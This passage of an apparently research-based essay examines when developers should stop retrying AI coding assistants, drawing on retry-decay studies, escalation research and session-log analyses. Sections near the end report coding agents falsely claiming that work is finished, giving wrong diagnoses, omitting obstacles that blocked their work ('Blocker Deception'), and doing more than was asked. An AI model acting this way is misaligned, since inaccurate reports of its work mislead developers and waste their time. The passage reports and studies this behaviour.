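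Alternatively, the conversation may be causing the failures. The assistant may keep building on a wrong diagnosis it wrote earlier, in which case a new conversation without that diagnosis would do better. If the bug is the only cause, starting again gains nothing. After a third failed fix, the cause therefore determines whether the developer should start a new chat or read the code directly.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) contains an unusually clear example of the first kind, although it concerns faults in an agent's tools rather than in its code. The experimenters let the agent's software automatically repeat a failed operation up to twice, after waits of one and two seconds. The operation eventually worked whenever the fault was temporary. When the fault was permanent, both retries failed in all 101 episodes. At the first failure, the agent could not see whether the fault was temporary,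 and therefore whether retrying would help.

### Success by attempt number

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly retries lose their value. They gave 18 language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a set of short programming exercises called HumanEval. Each model had one attempt at writing the code and five attempts at repairing it. They then fitted an exponential curve,

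E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the share of exercises solved at first, E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t and λ is the rate of decline. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

Halving at every attempt, as in the invented example, corresponds to a λ of 0.69. Among the 17 models with a fitted curve, the median λ was 0.76, so each attempt was about 47% as effective as the one before. The assumption that p halves is therefore about right for these models on these exercises. However, λ varied widely, from 0.12 to 1.33, and the curve fitted three of the models poorly. The curve also starts with writing the code, a different task from repairing it.

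Retries can be useful even when their effectiveness declines steeply. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 74% of the exercises on the first attempt and 82% after five repairs, so the repairs fixed about a third of its failures. Qwen2.5-Coder went from 76% to 94%, fixing three quarters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 94% on the first attempt and the rest in essentially one more, leaving too few failures to fit a curve. Long runs of retries are less useful. Adnan and Kuhn cite an earlier system in which the fifteen attempts after the fifth added only 2.4% in total.

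The researchers also tested fresh starts. At a point calculated from each model's rate of decline, they erased the conversation and gave the model only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. All nine models in the comparison did better with at least one of two restart points. Llama 3.1 rose from 73% to 82% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84% to 92%, but Devstral rose only from 94.5% to 95.1%. So part of the decline came from the conversation, not just from the difficulty of the remaining problems. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose the restart points using results from the same benchmark. Two of the models did slightly worse at the earlier restart point.

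A developer can thus reach a point where starting a new chat is worthwhile but sending another message in the old one isn't. In the invented example, suppose that after three failures a fresh start takes 5 minutes and has a 20% chance of success. It needs only a 5/60, or 8.3%, chance to be worth trying before the manual repair, so it is clearly worthwhile, while a fourth retry in the old chat is not.

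HumanEval is far too easy for current agents, and its exercises look little like a bug in a large project. Better evidence on recent models comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026). Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked through 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests taken from the histories of 140 real Python projects. Each request began in a new conversation, on the code the agent had left after the previous request, and hidden tests checked the result.

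In one part of the study, agents that had submitted faulty work were told once that verification had failed and given one chance to repair it. They fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures, or between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. In the invented example, a 4-minute attempt needs a 6.7% chance of success to be worthwhile, so even the lowest of these rates would justify a first retry. If an attempt took 10 minutes with review, a retry would not be justified for the weaker agents after a message that only reported the failure, but it would be for all of them if the developer named the failing test.

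The value of p therefore depends partly on what the developer writes. "Still not working" is close to the bare message in this experiment, and spending a minute to find and paste the failing test may roughly double the chance of success. The comparison is limited because the requests were for new behaviour rather than bug fixes, and a single repair round can't show how fast success falls by the third or fourth retry. Cuadron and Gupta also studied failures in work that the agent had treated as finished, whereas a developer often reports a symptom that the agent can reproduce.

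Starting over helps these agents too, but less than their average success rate suggests. On average, an agent completed a whole chain in 51% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 51% chance, at least one of eight would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the actual figure was 71%. All ten models failed on 16% of the chains in their first attempts. As with the 40 unfixable bugs above, some of the work was too hard for the agent to complete even in a new conversation.

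### What failed attempts leave behind

The rule also assumes that M stays fixed. M may rise if failed fixes remain in the code, because the developer must eventually understand or remove them.

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) had AI revise the same code ten times and checked for security flaws after each round. Flaws accumulated faster in later rounds than in early ones. This happened even when the prompt asked for better security, because the AI often introduced new, subtler flaws while removing obvious ones. The code generally looked more sophisticated after each round. More complex code tended to contain more flaws, which may help explain the acceleration.

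*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports the same pattern in Java and Python for three models, including GPT-5-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. The measured degradation depended heavily on the detection method. Static analysis, in which a program scans code for known kinds of fault, gave degradation rates between 4.2% and 10.5%. When a language model reviewed the meaning of the code, the measured degradation in reliability was 42.5% for GPT-5-Nano and 46.9% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of that gap may be false alarms, since language models are unreliable reviewers, but a clean scan isn't enough to show that repeated revision has done no harm.

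Neither study was about debugging. Their prompts were for changes such as extra features or stronger security. New features create more places for a flaw, and *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* found the steepest growth under the feature prompts. A debugging loop that changes the same three lines six times may do much less damage.

Cuadron and Gupta's results bear more directly on the problem. In 23% to 43% of attempts at a chain, depending on the model, the agent broke something that had worked, usually a feature it had built itself. Telling the agent that verification had failed raised the share of chains completed by 1 to 22 percentage points, but it also raised the share in which a working test broke at some stage by 3 to 9 points. Requests that began on broken code failed about twice as often as those that began on working code.

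The stopping rule can include such damage. If each failed attempt adds d minutes to the eventual manual repair, another attempt is worth making when

p > (c + d)/(M + d).

If each failure in the invented example with 4-minute attempts adds 10 minutes to the manual repair, that repair takes 80 minutes after two failures. A third attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 14/90, or 15.6%. Its chance is 12.5%, so the developer should stop after two failures rather than three.

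A developer who notices that the code is getting harder to repair but ignores the cause would draw the opposite conclusion. With manual repair at 80 minutes, the simple rule gives a threshold of 4/80, or 5%, which justifies a third attempt. If that attempt fails and raises M to 90 minutes, the rule justifies a fourth. Each failure makes manual repair look worse, so even a developer with no attachment to past investment keeps going, and the code keeps getting harder to repair. Undoing each failed change before the next attempt removes most of this problem.

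M can also fall. Reading a failed fix takes time, but the developer would have spent some of that time on the manual repair anyway. If what the developer learns from each failed fix shortens the manual repair by 5 minutes, then d is −5. With 10-minute attempts, the third attempt then needs only a 5/45, or 11.1%, chance of success, so it becomes worthwhile after all.

### How assistants get stuck

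A coding agent can make many failed attempts at a fix before the developer sees any result. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* found that agents repeatedly edited the same code without fixing the defect. It traced most of these failures to flawed reasoning, in which the agent settled on a wrong plan and kept to it. The tools studied used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so such loops may now be much more or less common. Tools that followed a fixed sequence of steps tended to fail earlier, by looking for the bug in the wrong place.

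Suppose that the agent in the web-shop session decides at the start that the browser is losing the discount code, when the server is actually discarding it. After each failed fix, the agent tries another way of storing the code in the browser, because it rereads its own diagnosis at each turn and "still not working" doesn't contradict it. Bugs can return in a similar way. One patch restores the discount but breaks the delivery price, and the next corrects the delivery price by undoing the line that restored the discount. If the developer reports only the latest symptom, the two patches can alternate for a long time.

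Errors also tend to become visible late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by agents using seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted each turn in which the agent reasons and acts as one step. By step 7, half of the runs had made the error that decided the outcome. By about step 12, half could no longer recover, and by about step 16, half had shown the first outward sign of trouble.

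Zhao and colleagues placed the point of no return in hindsight, where the agent stopped making any correct moves towards recovery, and they stress that a recovery might still have been possible. Even so, the order of events matters, because an agent that notices a problem at step 16 may have spent nine steps building on the mistake. If it then repairs the latest symptom, the original error remains.

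Agents are also poor judges of whether they have succeeded. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. An assistant's announcement that it has found the real cause should therefore barely raise a developer's estimate of p. In Bowen's terms, such an announcement makes the feedback more ambiguous, because it adds a hopeful interpretation to an otherwise plainly bad result.

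A second AI agent can sometimes fix a bug that the first could not. In the study of automated issue solving, two tools that used the same model each attempted 500 reported issues. OpenHands solved 60 that the other tool had missed, and missed 40 that the other tool solved. Switching tools after a failure would thus have worked in 24% of cases when switching to OpenHands and 17% when switching from it. In another test, a pair of agents, one supervising and correcting the other, solved 24 of 108 issues on which OpenHands alone had failed. A plain second run would probably have solved some of the same issues by luck, so these figures overstate the benefit of changing the tool or adding a supervisor. They are still well above the 6.7% chance of success that an attempt needs in the example.

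### Whether language models escalate

An agent that returns to the same failed plan resembles a person who can't give up a failing investment. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran OpenAI's o4-mini through 6,500 trials of Staw's investment scenario and variations on it to test whether language models show escalation of commitment.

Acting alone, the model gave an average of $4.65 million of the new $20 million to a division that had lost money after the model chose it, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the choice. Staw's students had done the reverse. They gave about $13 million to a failing division they had chosen themselves, which was more than they gave when someone else had chosen it. When the model advised an executive who proposed putting more money into a failing division, it did not support the plan in any of 500 trials.

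Two other set-ups produced very different results. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a division for more than twenty years and whose stock options depended on it. He was also going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. The model gave the declining division 69% of the money on average.

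That last result is hard to interpret. The prompt combined so many pressures that nobody can tell which of them mattered, and an executive whose wealth depends on a division has a selfish reason to fund it regardless of his past investment. The model may also have been writing the executive as a fictional character. When it decided alone, it may have behaved well because it recognised the test and knew the recommended answer, since Staw's experiment is famous and the prompts kept his dates of 1967 and 1972.

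The experiments involved no code, and a single model from 2025 can't represent the agents of late 2026. If the results do carry over, an agent working alone has little tendency to protect its past choices, and a wrong diagnosis that stays in the conversation better explains its near-identical patches. A new conversation should then help, because it removes the diagnosis. The result for two equals is a reason for caution about teams of agents, where one agent's agreement with another's plan may be weak evidence that the next fix will work.

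## Two opposed views of what repeated failure does to review

After six attempts in the web-shop session, the developer must decide whether to keep 140 changed lines containing a flaw that affects only parcels going abroad. One view is that the five failures make the developer less likely to find the flaw. The opposite view is that someone who has just watched the assistant fail five times will check the sixth attempt unusually carefully. Experiments give some support to both views, but none of those described here involved reviewing code.

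### Fatigue, lost understanding and relief

Starr and Storey's interviewees said they grew more tired and frustrated the longer a problem lasted, and a tired developer may skim the code under review. Tiredness comes from time and effort, whether or not the work succeeds. So if fatigue is what harms review, half an hour of failed fixes should do no more harm than half an hour of equally demanding work that went well, and a night's sleep should undo it.

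Rest would not restore lost understanding, because each fix that the developer leaves unread moves the program further from the version they last understood. After five unread fixes, the developer in the web shop knows what the page does but not how the server now treats a discount code, and could read all 140 lines slowly without seeing the flaw. But a developer who reads each failed fix to find out why it failed may know the checkout code better by the sixth attempt than someone whose first attempt worked.

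Relief should act suddenly, at the first success. The developer wanted the discount to stay, it stays, and checking the code now feels like a delay. This is a bad moment to relax, because a late success is more likely to be false than an early one. Suppose that an attempt has a chance g of really fixing the bug and a chance f of only making the symptom disappear. When the symptom disappears, the chance that the bug is still there is

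f/(f + g).

In the earlier invented example, the chance of a real fix starts at 50% and halves after each failure. If f is 2% throughout, an apparent success on the first attempt has a 2/52, or about 4%, chance of being false. On the fourth attempt that chance is 2/8.25, or 24%, and on the sixth it is 2/3.56, or 56%. The 2% is a guess and may not stay constant. But as long as real fixes become rare faster than false ones, the developer has more reason to check an apparent fix on the sixth attempt than on the first.

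### Looking for signs that the fix is working

People committed to a course of action may also look for evidence that it is going well. In *Information Requests in the Context of Escalation*, Conlon and Parks (1987) gave 72 MBA students a computer version of Staw's investment case and let them request files about the project's past or its future. Of the students responsible for an earlier failure, 75% asked for information about the past, compared with about 25% of the other students. They saw this as support for Staw's theory that people responsible for a failure look to the past.

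Later researchers often cited the result as proof that people search selectively for information that defends their decision. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, argue that it doesn't show this. Each group had only 12 students. Those responsible for failure most often chose the file that described the last five years' projects and explained why they succeeded or failed, which anyone trying to make a good decision would want to know. Schultze and colleagues asked other students to rate the files, and these students considered this one more useful for a good decision than the rest. The students also considered the files about the past less useful for self-justification than those about the future.

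Schultze and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of more than 40. Of the students responsible for a failure, 70% chose a file about the past, but so did 60% of those who had inherited a failure and 76% of those responsible for a success. The students also chose from a new set of expert opinions, some defending the original decision and others criticising it. Students responsible for a failure showed no special preference for a defence. Failure made students more interested in criticism, whoever had made the decision, with 35% choosing a defence after bad results and 50% after good ones. Two further experiments, one of which let students choose up to six items out of twelve, also found no bias in how students searched for information.

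The bias appeared in how participants judged the information they had. Those responsible for the original decision evaluated it in a way that favoured further investment, which partly explained why they invested more. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people can easily make their search look fair by asking for both sides, but may not notice themselves judging one side more harshly. They cite research showing that people pay more attention to information that contradicts their opinion and so find more weaknesses in it.

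If this carries over to debugging, the developer might run the right tests and open every changed file, yet explain away the line that keeps the old discount. The review would look thorough in session records, and measures such as reading time or the number of files opened would not reveal the problem.

In both experiments, choosing a file of information seemed to reduce escalation, even though the students never got to read it. Students responsible for a failure increased their investment only if the researchers had not first asked them to choose a file. Perhaps deciding what they needed to know made them think again. But this result is about persistence, and neither experiment tested whether a similar pause improves the checking of finished work.

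### How early confidence distorts the evidence

A developer may misread the evidence even with no decision of their own to defend. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) tested this with MBA students and mid-level managers, who considered whether a company should launch an improved truck valve. Some made the decision themselves and expected a success to advance their careers. Others gave their estimates anonymously to a boss, who decided. The participants later read that the product had won far less of the market than expected because of a production problem that nobody could fix. They also read the expected value of continuing and the larger sum the company was certain to receive if it stopped.

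Of the 130 participants in the analysis, 68 (52%) chose to continue. Those who had made the first decision were more likely to continue, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about the product. Participants who were more optimistic at the start judged the bad news more favourably than it deserved, whether or not they had made the first decision.

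They also changed how much weight they gave each factor. An analyst had told them that market share accounted for 70% of the product's prospects, the competitor's response for 22% and market growth for 8%. The new report didn't change those weights, but participants tended to give a factor more weight if they thought the news about it was better than expected, and less if they thought it was worse.

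An invented example shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose they judge progress by two signs, the bug and the number of errors in the server log, and score each between −5 and +5. The latest fix leaves the bug in place, which scores −3, but removes several errors, which scores +4. With a weight of 0.7 on the bug and 0.3 on the log, the total is −2.1 + 1.2, or −0.9. If the developer starts to weight the two signs equally, the total becomes +0.5. The session now seems to be going well, although the developer is still right about what happened to the bug and the log.

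Biyalogorsky and colleagues do not rule out a role for responsibility. Everyone in the experiment had formed an opinion on the launch, so nobody was a complete outsider. But their results suggest that early confidence can be enough, so a developer who takes over a session from a colleague might misread the evidence if the assistant's first explanation sounded convincing.

Better information may not correct the problem. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin found that senior executives tended to stay with failing products, and that giving them better information did not greatly reduce the bias.

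A person may also fail to recognise bad news as a sign of a problem. Keil, Depledge and Rai (2007), in *Escalation*, tested a model of how decision makers respond to negative feedback on a project. The less the decision makers recognised a problem, the more they escalated. Selective perception, the tendency to notice what fits one's expectations, affected both recognition and escalation. So did the illusion of control, the belief that one has more influence over the outcome than one has. A developer who thinks the right wording will finally produce the fix may be under that illusion, and may blame each failure on a badly written prompt.

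All these experiments measured decisions about whether to continue, or the beliefs behind those decisions. The conclusion that review suffers also assumes that someone who misjudged the failed fixes will misjudge the final change. That is possible, especially if the developer still believes the assistant's original diagnosis. But once the bug is gone, the developer no longer has to defend a failing course of action, and may find it easier to admit that the code is poor.

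### Losing confidence in a system that errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence for the opposite view. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people used information from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students would do. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw the results of 15 predictions by the model, by themselves or by both, while others saw none. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay over the next ten rounds.

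People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.5 or 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 or more among those who had not seen its results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce their willingness to rely on themselves.

The result also appeared in other settings. When people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it. Seeing those results had the same effect when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so pride in one's own work doesn't fully explain it. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In one experiment, however, the effect was not statistically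 significant among the people who had seen the model do better.

In these experiments, small errors could put people off a model even though it was the best option available. A developer whose coding assistant has just failed five times has a much better reason to lose confidence, so those failures should make the developer suspicious of the sixth fix.

However, Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people chose, not how carefully they checked its work. Participants had to accept or reject the model for all the paid rounds and could not correct individual predictions. A developer can use the sixth fix and still read it line by line. Someone who has lost confidence in the assistant might do that, or might write the fix by hand instead, leaving no AI-written change to review.

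The same researchers' follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. Developers can edit anything the assistant writes, so repeated failure may lead them to edit its code more rather than abandon the assistant. But a few small edits could also make a developer feel in control of a change they have not understood.

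People also do not distrust algorithms by default. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment likewise had more confidence in the model than in their own predictions until they saw its results. A developer may therefore trust the assistant at the start of a session and become more careful only after seeing it fail.

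### Why simple complacency is a poor explanation

Automation complacency is an obvious possible explanation for weak review of AI-written code. In a paper on how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the system's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. If a system has worked a hundred times, a busy person has little reason to check it closely the next time.

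Complacency would be more likely after a long run of fixes that all worked the first time. A developer who has just reported five failures has had a new reason to doubt the assistant every few minutes. If their review gets worse as the failures accumulate, it is probably not because they have come to assume the assistant works.

Repeated failure could make a developer review some parts of a change more carefully than others. In the web-shop session, all five failures concerned a discount that vanished from the page. The developer may have stopped trusting the assistant to fix that symptom while still assuming it had not changed the rules for foreign deliveries. They might then test the discount ten times and skip the server code.

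Divided attention could also lead to complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. A developer who answers emails while a coding agent works on the sixth fix is dividing their attention in this way, although the five failures should make them more inclined to check the agent's work.

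Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss automation bias, which leads people using an imperfect decision aid to miss problems because the aid did not flag them, or to act on its wrong advice. In debugging, the aid may be the test suite rather than the assistant. A developer who no longer believes anything the assistant writes may still accept its code because every test passes, even though no test covers a parcel going abroad. Parasuraman and Manzey report that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so telling developers to be careful may achieve little.

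These theories don't show what happens to code review in practice. Awan (2026) applied complacency theory to developers working alongside coding agents and found looser reviews, but also found them in projects where no agents were active.

### From approving each step to watching and interrupting

Repeated failure may change how developers oversee an agent without making them more or less careful overall. A developer can approve every edit and command before the agent carries it out, or let the agent work, watch what it does and interrupt when something looks wrong. A developer who moves from approving to watching will approve more steps without reading them, but doesn't necessarily exercise less control.

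Approving every step can become a habit. If an agent asks for permission thirty times in one session, the developer may click through most of the requests, including the one that matters. A developer who lets the agent run routine steps without approval has more attention left for its plan. Previous failures can also help, because a developer who has seen three useless attempts to store the discount code in the browser can stop the fourth as soon as the agent opens the same file.

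However, watching is the kind of task in which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency, particularly if the developer is doing something else at the same time. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the decisive error also tended to come well before any outward sign, so a developer who waits for a visible problem may often interrupt too late. Approving each step would show the developer the error sooner, but they would still have to recognise it.

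Interrupting the agent works well when it is heading in the wrong direction, such as editing the page when the fault is on the server. It is less likely to catch one wrong condition in an otherwise sensible change, so a developer who has watched the whole session still needs to read the final code.

### What each view predicts

The table shows what should happen as failures accumulate, assuming that the changes under review are equally difficult and contain equally many faults.

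| Measure | Review weakens | Scrutiny sharpens | Oversight changes form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per changed line | Falls | Rises | Falls at approval, but watching time rises |
| Edits before approval | Fewer | More | Fewer at the end, more corrections during the run |
| Acceptance rate | Rises | Falls, mainly for faulty changes | Rises for single steps, but more interruptions |
| Share of faults missed | Rises | Falls | Little change if interruptions catch as much as approvals did |

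Reading time needs the most cautious interpretation. Fatigue and relief should both shorten it, but a developer who has lost track of the code may read for longer and still miss more faults. A developer who judges the evidence too favourably may spend as long as before.

If the sixth fix is worse than the first, a developer might edit and reject more of it even if their standards have slipped, which would look like stricter review.

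Even the share of faults missed can fall without more careful review. Suppose a developer reviews 100 changes, of which 20 are faulty. A developer who loses faith in the assistant and rejects half the changes at random would miss only 10 faulty ones on average, but would also reject 40 good ones. Another who reads more carefully might also miss 10 while accepting all 80 good ones. A study has to count rejected good changes as well as missed faults, because the two developers would score the same on missed faults alone.

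The developers who reach a sixth attempt may also differ from those who do not. If failure makes people abandon the assistant, as algorithm aversion suggests, the most suspicious will often leave after the second or third attempt. Those who remain may have been more trusting from the start. Reviews after long loops could then be worse on average even if every developer became more careful with each failure. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning developers to get a working fix either at once or only after several failures, provided that few participants drop out.

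## Do developers stop too late? Evidence from session records

Most recorded sessions are short, but some contain long debugging loops. The records can't show whether developers in those loops should have stopped earlier, because they include the attempts developers made but almost nothing about what else they could have done.

### How often fixes fail

The most detailed counts come from *Programming by Chat*, in which Tang and colleagues analysed 11,579 Cursor and GitHub Copilot sessions from 899 developers. The developers had used SpecStory to save their chats in their project files, and had made those files public. Nobody set them a task or watched them, so the chats show ordinary work between September 2024 and March 2026. But the developers were mostly early adopters, and two thirds of the projects had a single contributor. The sample leaves out agents that run in a terminal, and the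 chats don't reliably record clicks, such as accepting or rejecting a change.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the developers' messages into 20 types, and a message could belong to more than one. Its only other context was the developer's previous message and the assistant's latest reply. Two researchers labelled 400 messages by hand to check the model's labels. Averaged over the 20 types, 77% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it assigned 85% of the labels it should have. Its counts are good enough for broad comparisons, but small differences between them mean little.

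As noted in the opening section, 24.00% of messages reported a failure and 3.76% signalled that an earlier fix had failed. So about one failure report in six was explicitly about a failed fix. There were about 2,800 of these messages, or one for every four sessions. The true number is probably higher, because when a developer responded to a failed fix by pasting a new error message without comment, the model may have counted the message only as an error log.

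Most sessions were too short for a long debugging loop. In 58% of all sessions, the developer sent three messages or fewer, which leaves room for about two reports of a failed fix. Such reports made up 1.06% of messages in these short sessions and 4.21% in longer ones.

Tang and colleagues sorted the 4,864 longer sessions into six groups by the order in which message types appeared. One group, which they call failure-driven debugging, contained 968 sessions, or 8% of the whole sample. Failure reports made up 53% of its messages. These sessions typically began with a request for a change, which led to unexpected behaviour. Failure reports rose from 44% to 60% of messages as the session went on. Even in this group, a typical session had only six to eight messages, and so perhaps three or four failure reports. The groups overlap heavily, so the 8% is approximate.

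Another group of 896 sessions ran much longer, with a median of 27 messages, and the longest session in the sample had 156. But the developers in that group alternated between building, debugging and checking, often working on several things at once, so a long session isn't necessarily a long debugging loop.

Tang and colleagues report the lengths of unbroken runs for two types of message, and these were also short. Only a quarter of the runs of pasted error logs had more than one message. The average was 1.43 messages, and the longest was 13. Runs of requests to modify code averaged 1.57 messages, and the longest was 27.

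These averages probably understate the length of debugging loops, because a run ends when the developer rewords the problem. In the web-shop session, the second message adds a fact about the browser and the third only reports the same result, so the method could split one loop of six attempts into several runs. Developers in the sample often alternated between describing a symptom and reporting that a fix had failed.

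The long runs that do occur can contain very little information. The prompt log in which Sato found nine messages about one defect also contains a run of eleven messages. Nine of them are nearly identical reports of failure, and only two add anything new. Sato interprets the repetition as a sign that the user had few words left to distinguish one attempt from the last. The log belonged to the participant with the most technical resources in the study, so inexperience is a poor explanation.

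Tang and colleagues view short messages more charitably, as probes that take little effort. If "still not working" is enough for the assistant to find the fault, the developer has avoided diagnosing it, and if it isn't, they can add detail later. That is a fair account of the first one or two such messages, but the developer in Sato's log added detail at only two of eleven opportunities.

### Clusters of failed fixes and the effect of a new chat

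To see which messages tend to follow each other, Tang and colleagues calculated a ratio called lift. For two types of message, A and B, it is

lift = P(next message is B, given that this one is A) / P(any message is B).

A lift of 1 means A makes no difference to the chance of B. If 4% of all messages report a failed fix, but 12% of messages straight after such a report do, the lift is 3.

Within a session, a developer's message was 5.19 times as likely as average to report a failed fix if their previous message had reported one. Given how common these reports are, one probably follows another 15% to 20% of the time, depending on how we count messages with several labels. Failed fixes therefore cluster, but the developer's next message after reporting one is usually of some other type.

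Tang and colleagues also paired the last message of each session with the first message of the next session in the same project. The lift across these pairs was much lower, at 1.19, so a developer who ended one session by reporting a failed fix was only slightly more likely than usual to start the next with such a report.

Starting a new chat may be a useful reset, as it was in Adnan and Kuhn's tests. Tang and colleagues think developers often did this to clear the context while continuing the same task. A long chat may also be less useful than it seems. OpenAI explained when it announced GPT-6 Astra that models have traditionally summarised long sessions to save space, and that each summary can leave out details about why a fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes instead, which weakens this argument for starting again.

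However, the drop could also come from how people open a conversation. A new chat contains no earlier fix, so "still not working" would make no sense as its first message. If the developer in the web shop left the old chat with the discount still missing, they would have to describe the bug from the beginning. The model would classify that message as a symptom description, even though it starts the seventh attempt.

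The figures for other messages support this explanation. Messages confirming that something worked had a lift of 6.08 within sessions but almost zero from one session to the next, presumably because developers don't open a new chat to report a success. Opening messages were also about twice as long as later ones, averaging 1,003 characters against 499. A developer may also have fixed the bug by hand between sessions, or returned days later to do something else. The fall from 5.19 to 1.19 is therefore weak evidence that new chats solve problems.

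Another study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that trouble often continues from one session to the next. It covers 20,574 sessions from code editors and terminals. About 14,800 were again SpecStory exports, so the two samples must overlap considerably. The rest came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs that developers agreed to share.

The researchers looked for what they call misalignment, a breakdown between developer and agent that the developer reveals by pushing back. GPT-5.4 extracted candidate episodes and then checked them against the conversation, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts judged 93% of a random sample of 200 to be genuine.

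After a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same project had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. The second episode could involve a different problem, and a difficult project or a poor agent would cause trouble in both sessions. But among pairs of troubled sessions, faulty code in the first was followed by faulty code in the second 1.61 times as often as chance would predict, so many developers' problems evidently continued after they opened a new chat.

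### How the breakdowns ended

The logs rarely show how an episode ended, so we can't tell from them even how often persistence succeeded. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in 9.33% of episodes, and the outcome of the rest is unknown.

A session with an unknown outcome may still have ended with the bug fixed. A developer whose fix works has little reason to tell the assistant so, and may close the chat or ask for something else. In *Programming by Chat*, only 2.65% of messages confirmed a success, while 24.00% reported a failure. A log also ends the same way whether the last fix worked, the developer repaired the code by hand, or the team dropped the feature.

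Among the 1,504 visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49% of cases and without pushback in 2.99%. The developer took over in the remaining 5.52%. The 91.49% covers only episodes known to have been resolved, so it is not the probability that pushback works. If a developer pushed back five times without success and then left, the episode would count as unknown.

The researchers counted about 83 takeovers, where the developer stopped asking and did the work themselves, in more than 16,000 episodes. They believe this figure is too low, because they could count a takeover only if the developer mentioned it in the chat. Someone who decides to repair the checkout code by hand usually does it without telling the AI.

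Takeovers were most common, at 13.33%, when the agent had done more than the developer asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that undoing the extra work, sometimes with one click, is easier than explaining to the agent what to undo. If that's right, these developers took over when fixing the problem themselves was quick, in line with the stopping rule.

In 90.50% of these breakdowns, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust, while 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. The main reason to stop earlier is therefore to save time.

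### False reports of success

A developer may also persist because the agent has given a misleading account of its work. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of episodes, mostly premature claims that something was finished or working. In one episode, the developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer then sent back an error, caused by a missing database column that the feature needed.

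The 22.58% is a share of the breakdowns developers complained about, so it does not measure how many of an agent's success reports are false. It excludes false reports that nobody noticed. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but breakdowns of all kinds became rarer over the same period, so developers may not have encountered more false reports. The growth was not statistically significant when editor and terminal sessions were analyzed separately. Part of it may be due to the rising number of terminal sessions, where false reports were more common.

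In a debugging loop, a false claim that a bug is fixed usually does limited harm, because the developer tests the fix and sees that it failed. A false claim about the cause can waste more time. In another episode, a developer pasted build errors that named particular files. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the current project and blamed outdated settings at the hosting service, so the developer cleared caches and created placeholder files until another build produced the same errors in the same files. The agent's wrong diagnosis is enough to explain this wasted work, without appealing to sunk costs.

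The agent can also mislead by leaving something out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under "Blocker Deception". These test results may not match what developers see in daily use. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects alignment tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened.

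If an agent doesn't report an obstacle, the developer could stop too early or too late. Suppose the agent working on the web shop can't open the file that contains the discount rules, and changes the page instead. If it mentions this, the developer can provide the file, and the next attempt has a much better chance. Otherwise, the developer sees only another failed fix. They may decide the bug is beyond the assistant and give up one message too early, or keep rewording a request that can't succeed without the file.

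### Who gives up

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026, and compares people who gave up with people who carried on. A model rated how expert the user seemed at the task in each transcript, on five levels from novice to expert, and checked it for signs of trouble, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. When there was strong evidence of trouble, novices abandoned 19% of their sessions, while users at the other levels abandoned 5% to 7%. Anthropic concludes that the least experienced users are more likely to give up when they struggle, and that part of the value of expertise is the ability to steer the agent.

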